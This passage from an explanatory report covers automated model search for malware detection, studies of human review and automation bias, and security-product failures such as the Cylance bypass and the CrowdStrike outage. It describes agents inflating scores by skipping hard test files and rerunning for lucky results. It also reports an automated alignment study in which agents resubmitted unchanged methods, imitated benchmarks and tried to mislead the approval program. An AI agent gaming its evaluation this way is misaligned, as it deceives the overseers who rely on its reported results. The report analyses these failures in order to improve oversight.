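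Readers of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing such errors. Luo and colleagues had another language model look for four kinds of error in sets of projects. Half the projects in each set contained the error, which the researchers had planted in some cases. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the code and logs as well, it was right 74% of the time but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

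### Raising the score without improving the detector

An agent that controls its own evaluation can go wrong without any intent to cheat. Suppose that a malware detector is tested on 10,000 malicious files, and that 1,000 of them are packed or altered in ways that make the program for extracting features report errors. The detector catches 8,550 of the 9,000 normal files but only 100 of the 1,000 damaged ones, so its true positive rate is

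$$\frac{8{,}550 + 100}{10{,}000} = 86.5\%$$

The agent now tidies up the evaluation code so that it skips any file that causes an error. The rate becomes

$$\frac{8{,}550}{9{,}000} = 95.0\%$$

The detector is the same as before. A programmer glancing at the change would see ordinary error handling, and a loop that keeps every change that raises the score would keep this one. The detector may then get worse, because features that help only with damaged files no longer affect the score, and the agent could remove them to make the program faster.

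Putting the evaluation code and test data where the agent can't change them prevents the error above, but the agent can still get a better result by chance. Rudd and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.1 points in detection rate between training runs, so an agent that trains an unchanged design ten times and keeps the best result can expect a detection rate about 4.8 points above the average. The network it keeps may be somewhat better than the other nine. But if the agent made a small change to the design before each run, it would probably attribute the gain to the change.

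### Automated research on AI safety

Agents have been more successful in a recent AI safety experiment, where the researchers put much more effort into protecting the evaluation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train language models to avoid ten common failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors worked on the study through Anthropic, which makes the Claude models that powered the agents.

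For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short description of it. It then trained a small language model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

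$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect 1.0. The program combined these shares across the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3.

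Chen and colleagues hid the test examples from the agents, and the program rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark hidden from the agents. The researchers then tested a leading method for each failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements mostly persisted. When agents optimized a single benchmark, however, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. An agent that improves a malware detector on one dataset may likewise fail to improve it on others.

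For seven of the ten failures, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Language-model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers paid the human participants $150.

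According to the paper, this should not be treated as a direct comparison. The agents could learn from each result and try again, but the people had one attempt and saw no results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which makes it too high. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities too much to pass. A fairer comparison would also give people 48 hours to revise their methods, then test both sides' final choices on fresh data.

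The team also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, which suggests that an expert's first idea added little. Human expertise still shaped every run, because all the agents began with a survey of published research and people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

The agents sometimes broke those rules. A language model searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that approved methods (some cases fell into more than one group). None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number could be higher, because the model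 that confirmed the cheating, Claude Opus 4.8, also powered the agents and may not have recognized some tricks as cheating.

In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been optimizing its score on that audit, so this result has less independent support than those for the small models.

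*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the greater danger is in research that is hard to check, where agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, and they say their results may not apply to research that is hard to check. In malware detection, an agent can measure how many labeled files its detector catches, but it gets no such feedback about a new malware family that every source has labeled harmless.

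## Studies of the people who use automated tools

Companies usually rely on people to catch the mistakes that software can't detect. How much this helps depends on what people check and how well they check it. Interviews can show what people choose to check, but measuring how well they do it takes experiments, because people can't report the errors they overlooked.

### What users keep and what they hand over

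Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work (*Whither AutoML?*, 2021). On average, the participants had five years of experience with machine learning, and all but two had formal training in it. None built malware detectors, but two worked on detecting fraud, where opponents also adapt.

The researchers charted which tasks each person did by hand and which they left to software. The table shows how many people were in each group for nine of the tasks.

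| Task | By hand | Both | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Labeling data | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning and exploring data | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Building features | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Turning business needs into a goal for the model | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing the type of model | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Tuning hyperparameters | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Adjusting or checking predictions | 7 | 0 | 2 |
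| Putting the model into use | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The participants automated the search for a model but did most of the surrounding work themselves. Data preparation took about half of their time. Many of them also built models by hand to check the tool's results, so the division between automated and manual work was less clear than it appears in the table.

The data scientists had good reasons to check the tools' results. One data scientist's tool reported 94% accuracy, but the team got nowhere near that in its own tests and went back to building models by hand. Another said that the tool detected data leakage only when a column had a correlation of about 99.99% with the answer. A column can reveal the answer with a much lower correlation. For example, if a laboratory ran malware in the morning and evening and harmless programs at midday, the time of day would identify the malware perfectly, but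 its correlation with the answer could be close to zero.

Six of the 16 said they switched to building models entirely by hand for their most important projects, because they had to be able to justify the design.

### How users work around the tools

*AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 users in mid-2022 about how they coped with the tools' limits. Two of them called AutoML a "double black-box" because it hides both how the model works and how the software found it.

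One user at a financial company compared each new model's credit scores with those of an older model that the company trusted, and treated large differences as a warning. A malware team could do the same to find files on which two detectors disagree, but this would not reveal a malware family that both detectors miss.

Another user's tool reported only precision, so the team had to calculate other measures itself. Precision alone can be misleading, because a detector that flags ten files, all of them malicious, has a precision of 100% even if it misses 990 other malicious files.

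A third user set a minimum score and let the software deploy any new model that reached it. This removes people from the release decision, so safety depends entirely on the score. AutoGluon's ransomware model would have passed any such test because of its leaked timestamp.

Sun and colleagues found that experienced users devised more of these workarounds, while people with less expertise relied on the tool's built-in features. Less expert users are therefore the least likely to make extra checks, even though they need them most.

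*Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) reports similar worries from 29 data scientists, analysts and managers. One predicted that people would "make horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them". Another wanted to restrict AutoML to trained data scientists. But only eight of the 29 were actively using AutoML, and neither of these two was, so their warnings are based more on expectation than on experience.

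One manager, an active user, argued the opposite. The manager said that people with doctorates would build better predictions but are almost never available, so the real choice is between an analyst's decent model and no model. This argument is strong for tasks where mistakes do little harm, but weaker for malware detection, because a bad detector can block harmless files on every customer's computer.

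Some companies were also cutting back on human checks. A manager at a consulting firm told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that the firm was removing as many steps as it could that required someone to look at a chart. Others doubted that every analyst who noticed a bad forecast would know how to fix it.

All these interviews are at least four years old, so some of the complaints may no longer apply. For example, AutoGluon users can now declare a time order in their data. The division of labor may also differ for people who use language-model agents, which can clean data and write features as well as tune models.

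### Information that raises trust

*Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) tested how the information on the screen affects trust. The researchers, several of whom worked at IBM, showed 20 students screenshots from an IBM tool that had built four models for approving loans. Each student saw a basic version and a version with one addition, either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool had built its features. Half the students saw the basic version first.

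With the basic version, 17 of the 20 students said they would not deploy any of the models. With the addition, 16 said they would deploy at least one. Their average trust rating rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5.

The students' trust rose even though the models were the same in both versions. The increase could still be reasonable if the charts resolved a real doubt. But the experiment included no model with a planted fault, so it can't show whether the extra information helps people reject bad models or just makes them more comfortable with all models.

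The students also ranked 27 pieces of information by how much each mattered for trust. Performance scores came first, and the meaning of each column came fourth. How the tool had split the data into training and test sets came 24th, although a score can mean very little without that information. DREBIN, the Android malware detector, scored 0.91 on a random split but 0.58 on newer apps. Professionals might rank the items differently, but a tool designed around these students' preferences would put the 0.91 at the top of the screen and leave out how the data was split.

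### Assistants in security operations centers

A security operations center is a team that monitors an organization's systems and investigates alerts. Recent studies of these teams mostly concern assistants based on language models, which help analysts judge alerts but don't build classifiers. These studies are still useful here because they show how security staff respond to automated assessments.

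For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent more than a year inside one such center and built an assistant that its analysts could use during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, the analysts reused the assistant's output in the report that closed the ticket.

This figure measures what people did, so it is better evidence than an opinion, but it doesn't show that the output was correct. An analyst who verified every sentence and one who pasted the text unread would both count as reusing it. Most tickets in these centers also turn out to be unimportant. If 95 in 100 were, an assistant that called every ticket unimportant would be right 95% of the time, and analysts might well reuse its text that often.

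The analysts trusted the assistant more as they adapted it to their needs. Their changes may have made it more accurate, or people may be more comfortable with a tool they helped shape.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) includes a case study of another assistant, CyberAlly. Analysts at first checked all of its suggested alerts by hand, which was sensible because the underlying language model had made wrong assumptions about security events until the developers trained it on relevant data. The framework recommends giving an assistant more independence as it proves reliable. But analysts would still have to check at least a random sample of its work to collect the evidence that would reveal a later decline.

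*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. It credits analysts with, among other things, knowledge of the context and the ability to recognize threats unlike those in the training data.

### What an analyst needs to question a verdict

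Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues point out in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* that security tools based on machine learning have a reputation for not explaining their decisions. According to the paper's supplement, eight of the practitioners they studied did reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works), seven did intrusion detection and four analyzed alerts. A reverse engineer can test a detailed claim about a file's code, but an analyst with a long queue of alerts needs an explanation they can check in a few minutes.

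A list of the features that influenced the verdict helps, but the analyst also has to know whether those features are good evidence. For the botnet traffic in the original CICIDS2017 data, an explanation that named the connection resets would have been accurate, but an analyst would have needed the raw recording to see that the resets came from failed connections.

Large ensembles make even the list of features harder to produce. A person can follow a single decision tree from top to bottom. The untuned EMBER2024 detector has 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each. If the trees are full and evenly balanced, each file passes six tests per tree, or

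$$500 \times 6 = 3{,}000$$

tests in all. Averaging 16 such models, as some malware researchers do, raises the number to 48,000. Software can summarize these tests by estimating how much each feature contributed, but the summary leaves out most of the ways in which features work together. AutoML tools often add models of other types to the ensemble, which makes it harder still to trace a verdict.

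One fraud specialist told Xin and colleagues about having to study the documentation of some 300 algorithms to explain a decision about a single transaction to a businessperson. Another participant had full access to the tool's logs and the networks it had designed, but still had "no idea" what the networks were doing. A third rewrote a model as a set of if-then rules to make it predictable. Such rules are easier to question but may be less accurate than the original model.

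Researchers also need to test whether explanations improve decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged real and false alerts with four styles of explanation. The software recorded each time someone changed their judgment after reading an explanation. Such a change shows that the explanation had an effect, but the first judgment may have been correct, so the researchers measured accuracy as well as trust.

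### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer with this habit adds little protection.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants did identification tasks with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The researchers estimated how often people followed wrong advice on easy tasks, adjusting for differences such as background in AI.

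| Group | Followed the wrong advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.3% | 4.4% to 12.1% |
| General public | 18.2% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

Neither a background in AI nor a better score in the practice round had a clear effect. The cadets did better, but they differ from the public in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that their training was the reason.

Security analysts may behave differently from both groups. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Three others also used experts on realistic tasks and found only weak signs of bias.

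This is encouraging for security teams, but an analyst with hundreds of similar alerts to clear has some of the same incentives as an online worker. The time available may matter more than the bias. In the earlier example of a company that scans a million files, the better detector raised 1,949 alarms, of which 999 were false. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 162 hours. A team that had only 80 hours and picked alarms at random would check 960, including about 492 false ones.

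| | Analysts follow 8.3% of wrong verdicts | Analysts follow 18.2% of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms corrected | 451 | 402 |
| False alarms checked but accepted | 41 | 90 |
| False alarms never checked | 507 | 507 |

The error rates come from a different kind of task, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, lack of time leaves far more false alarms in place than automation bias does, even at the public's error rate. The detector also misses 50 malicious files, which the reviewers never see because they raise no alarm.

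Reviewers who find a fault also need the authority to act on it. Xin and colleagues describe a financial company where a model had to pass a security review before release. A social network released its models in stages under human supervision, so someone could stop a bad model before it reached every user. The user who deployed any model above a minimum score had no such stage. The interview studies didn't measure how often reviewers stopped a faulty model, so they can't show how well these arrangements work.

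### People and AutoML together

Xin and colleagues concluded from participants' accounts that people and AutoML achieve more together than either does alone. One participant, a researcher, found that the tool's pipeline was too complicated, for example, so they restricted the search to a single simple type of model and got better results. On a five-point scale, participants rated the tools 4.1 for improving speed and 3.88 for improving model quality. They had chosen to use AutoML, so they may have been more favorable than people who had tried it and given up.

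The malware experiment on busy cloud servers comes closer to measuring the effect, because the automated search beat the best ready-made network only after the researchers noticed a poor result and enlarged the design. But nobody had tuned the ready-made network for malware, so the experiment didn't measure what an expert could have achieved alone.

In the AI safety experiment with automated researchers, by contrast, agents that started from human ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. But the people in that experiment contributed only a first idea, while the malware researchers looked at a result and decided what to change.

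To compare AutoML alone, an expert alone and the two together, researchers would have to give all three the same malware data and the same amount of time, then test them on later files. They would also need to plant faults in the data, such as a leaked timestamp. With clean data, the trial would measure how well the expert chooses models, but not the benefit of having someone who notices a suspiciously high score.

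## Failures in deployed security products, and checks before release

Some faults in security products become apparent only after release. In three well-documented cases, Microsoft's email filter blocked legitimate mail, outside researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, and a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. It is unknown whether Microsoft or Cylance used AutoML to build their models, and CrowdStrike's fault was not in a model. The cases are therefore evidence about how companies release and monitor detectors, regardless of whether people or software designed them.

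### Mail that a model mistook for spam

On April 22, 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, began marking legitimate messages as spam, mostly ones with links to Adobe. Microsoft explained that these messages resembled those used in spam attacks, and fixed the fault after 50 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*.

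The false warnings also caused a data leak. Some users, apparently wanting a second opinion, uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files to ANY.RUN, an online service that analyzes suspected malware. The files contained sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN responded by making the analyses private.

On April 25, the day after Microsoft fixed the Adobe problem, Exchange Online also began wrongly flagging mail from Gmail as spam. Users noticed that day, as BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports, but Microsoft did not finish restoring the previous version of the model until May 1. Microsoft gave the same explanation as for the Adobe messages and did not disclose how many customers were affected, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*.

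Some administrators had to diagnose the problem themselves. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, posted on Microsoft's forum on April 30, janakkhadka (2025) asked other users for help because the same email would reach one recipient and go into quarantine for another. The administrator had not at first found the problem among the faults Microsoft announces in its portal.

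The filter had labeled these messages "High Confidence Phish", so a company that sends analysts only uncertain cases would probably have missed them.

Hand-written rules can do similar damage. In February 2026, an updated rule about web addresses caused Exchange Online to quarantine legitimate mail for more than seven days, according to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026). Microsoft began its investigation with information from customer support, put the affected web addresses on an allow list on the first day, and expected new mail to get through. Two days into the incident, customers reported more quarantined messages, and on February 9 Microsoft ran into another problem unblocking the addresses. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) reproduces these updates. Microsoft could not confirm until February 12 that the fault had stopped affecting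 new messages, and it still had to release some of the old ones.

Microsoft doesn't always make clear whether a failure came from a learned classifier or a set of rules, as in two anti-spam incidents. In September 2025, an "anti-spam service" wrongly flagged more than 6,000 web addresses that appeared inside other addresses, according to Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025). A year later, an "anti-spam model" delayed mail from outside organizations for about seven hours. Microsoft took about three hours to identify the model and started disabling it, then found that a separate rule was still holding up some messages, according to IsDown's *Users may experience delays sending and receiving email messages from external domains* (2026).

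### A blind spot in a malware detector

On July 18, 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could alter malicious files so that CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product based on machine learning, would accept them. Skylight had not told Cylance beforehand, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* (SC Media) reports that the product missed almost 90% of the 384 malicious programs Skylight had altered.

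Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), confirmed the fault but rejected Skylight's claim that the bypass was "universal", saying that it got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Skylight's results partly support this objection, since the detector still caught some altered files. But it missed nearly nine in ten of them, which is a general weakness.

By July 21, three days after the announcement, BlackBerry had fixed the version that scored files in the cloud. It promised an update within days for the software on customers' own computers. These dates don't show how long the weakness had existed, and it is unknown whether criminals had already used it.

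According to CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, Cylance's repair had three parts. The company added tampering checks to the program that extracts features, changed the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. An ordinary AutoML search would probably have kept those features if they helped classify unaltered files, so removing them required someone who knew that an attacker could easily change them.

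CERT/CC expected the repair to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution, because the flaw belonged to a broader class of weaknesses in machine learning. BlackBerry's *Bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) describes how the company later asked an outside laboratory, SE Labs, to test the new version and point out anything that needed more work.

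In another post about the fix, BlackBerry (2019) wrote that machine-learning models "do require periodic retraining". Retraining on newer files might not have helped here, because the new model could have learned to rely on the same features if the training data contained no altered files.

### One validator and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. It contains machine-learning models, but it also receives frequent updates with detection patterns that engineers write. One of these updates caused the outage of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such patterns as separate from the company's AI models.

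In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern defined with 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests didn't expose the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the last input. CrowdStrike released four patterns of this type in March and April, and all of them worked.

On July 19, a new pattern required a specific value in the 21st input. CrowdStrike's automated validator approved the pattern because the validator was written for a sensor that supplied 21 inputs. The sensor supplied only 20, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list in memory and Windows crashed.

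CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The fault was noticeable without a monitoring system because the computers stopped working. Withdrawing the update protected only computers that had not yet received it. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

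CrowdStrike had released the pattern without further tests because the March stress test had gone well, it trusted the validator, and the earlier patterns had worked. None of these reasons involved a specific value in the 21st input. A second check adds little if it relies on the same wrong assumption as the first, and the leaked timestamp in AutoGluon's ransomware model got past its test for a similar reason.

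CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor, including the AI models inside it, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection patterns skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new attacks. Delaying them leaves some customers unprotected for longer, but if the first stage had covered 1% of the affected computers, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

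CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for detection patterns, more tests, and a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Customers can now choose when to receive these updates. The sensor can also put a computer into safe mode if it keeps crashing, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

### Why missed attacks leave fewer records

The people affected by a false alarm usually have a reason to complain, such as a missing invoice or a program that won't start, and somebody looks for the cause. When a filter lets a phishing message through, the recipient may not recognize it, and a victim who discovers a resulting theft months later may never connect it with the filter. Even if the security company finds out, it has less reason to publish the details, because they could damage its reputation and help other attackers.

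A calculation shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose a filter checks a million messages, of which 10,000 are phishing. It wrongly blocks 0.1% of the 990,000 legitimate messages and misses 5% of the phishing. People report a fifth of the wrongly blocked messages but only 2% of the missed phishing.

| Type of error | Actual errors | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate message blocked | 990 | 198 |
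| Phishing message missed | 500 | 10 |

The filter produces about twice as many false alarms as missed phishing emails, but the ratio among reported errors is about 20 to one. If the share of phishing missed doubled to 10%, the total number of reports would rise only from 208 to 218. The reporting rates are invented, and a company that trains its staff to report phishing would hear about more of the missed attacks. The true rates are hard to measure because nobody has a list of the attacks that everyone missed.

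Public notices show a similar pattern. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-05 08:04)* (2025) reproduces 22 notices about Microsoft's online services. Two concern false alarms, about Gmail messages and Adobe links. Only one concerns a filter that was too lenient, which identified messages as potential phishing but sent them to the junk folder instead of quarantine. Microsoft had fixed this by the next day, according to Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (4 degradations at 2025-05-06 08:03)* (2025). None of the notices is about phishing that the filter took for harmless mail. Such messages may still have got through, since Microsoft uses these notices to announce service faults and has little reason to list every missed attack.

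Cylance's blind spot is publicly known because outsiders looked for it and published their findings. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, has an entry on it that reproduces BlackBerry's own post. Criminals who found the weakness first would have had good reason to keep it secret. Incident records are therefore good evidence that a type of failure can happen, but poor evidence of how often unnoticed failures happen compared with obvious ones.

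### Which check catches which fault

A company can catch many faults before they reach every customer, but the checks differ in what they detect and how much human work they need. In the table, "yes" means software can run the check by itself once a person has set it up and decided what counts as a failure.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss | Can it run without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
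| Test on files newer than the training data | Poor performance on recent attacks, and scores inflated by a random split | Recent malware that has the wrong label | Yes, if the dates are reliable |
| Tests on known attack families | A new model that no longer recognizes an old threat | Families and alterations missing from the tests | Partly, because people must choose and update the tests |
| Running beside the old model without acting | Sudden changes in the verdicts on live data | Attacks that both models miss | Partly, because people must judge the disagreements |
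| Staged release | Crashes, and faults that appear only on some customers' systems | Attacks missed silently at every stage | Yes |
| Alarm-rate limits | A sudden flood of false alarms | Faults that affect only a small group of items | Yes |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it stops a known fault from spreading | Harm already done | Yes, if another check triggers it |
| Regular labeling of a sample by experts | Missed attacks and wrong labels | Attacks too rare to appear in the sample | No |

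Running the new model beside the old one would probably have exposed the Gmail fault before any customer lost mail. The new model would have flagged for quarantine many messages that the old one delivered, and a person checking a few dozen would have seen that they were ordinary emails.

The same check would have crashed customers' computers if CrowdStrike had used it as the first test of its update, because the sensor crashed when it evaluated the pattern, before it could act on any verdict. The company needed to test the update on its own machines first. A monitor for a staged release must also count the computers that stop reporting, since a crashed computer can't send an error message.

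Limits on the alarm rate work best when a company sets them for separate groups. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, including 50,000 from Gmail, and normally blocks 2% of the messages from every source. A new model then wrongly blocks another 2,500 Gmail messages. Total blocks rise from 20,000 to 22,500, which could easily be an ordinary fluctuation, but blocks of Gmail messages rise from 1,000 to 3,500, which is much harder to overlook.

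A lower limit on the number of alarms can help find missed attacks, but it can't confirm them. In the earlier example of a company that checks 100,000 files a month, a new malware family went undetected and alarms fell from 1,049 to 859. An automatic limit could flag this 18% fall. But a quieter month with 800 malicious files, all from known families, would also produce 859 alarms. An analyst would have to examine some of the files the detector had let through to find out which had happened.

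The company must also decide what the software should do when a limit is exceeded. If too many alarms turned the detector off, attackers could disable it before the real attack by sending a lot of obvious malware. Returning to the previous model is safer, though that model may be worse at recognizing the newest attacks.

Rollback works only if the old model is still usable, so a team that upgrades a tool such as AutoGluon has to keep the old software along with the old model. Even after a filter is corrected, somebody may still have to find and release a week's worth of quarantined mail, as Microsoft's February 2026 incident shows.

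None of the standard checks would reliably have found Cylance's blind spot. A test on known malware families could have found it only if someone had thought to include files altered in a similar way. Companies can hire outsiders to look for such weaknesses before release, though BlackBerry hired SE Labs after the fact. Software can then repeat the tests on every new model, so an expert doesn't have to rediscover the same attack each time.

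### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing guidance on how organizations should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI and use AI for defense. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and covers the protection of AI systems, their use in defense, and attacks that use AI. Lawyers writing for the National Law Review highlighted its emphasis on human oversight of actions taken through AI and on training staff to understand the limits of AI systems. The comment period ended on January 30, 2026, and NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, lists the profile as still under review. The draft is not law, and its details may change.

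In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries also published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as power plants and water pumps. The guidance recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. Automated mistakes are particularly dangerous in these systems because blocking a harmless command could stop a machine that people depend on.

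The European Union's AI Act goes further and legally requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision and stop the system. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

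Most malware detectors and spam filters probably fall outside this duty. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. But according to recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A power company's malware detector would therefore not be high-risk merely because it protects a power station. This exclusion would not cover a system that also decides when to shut down a turbine for safety reasons, because cybersecurity would not be its only purpose.
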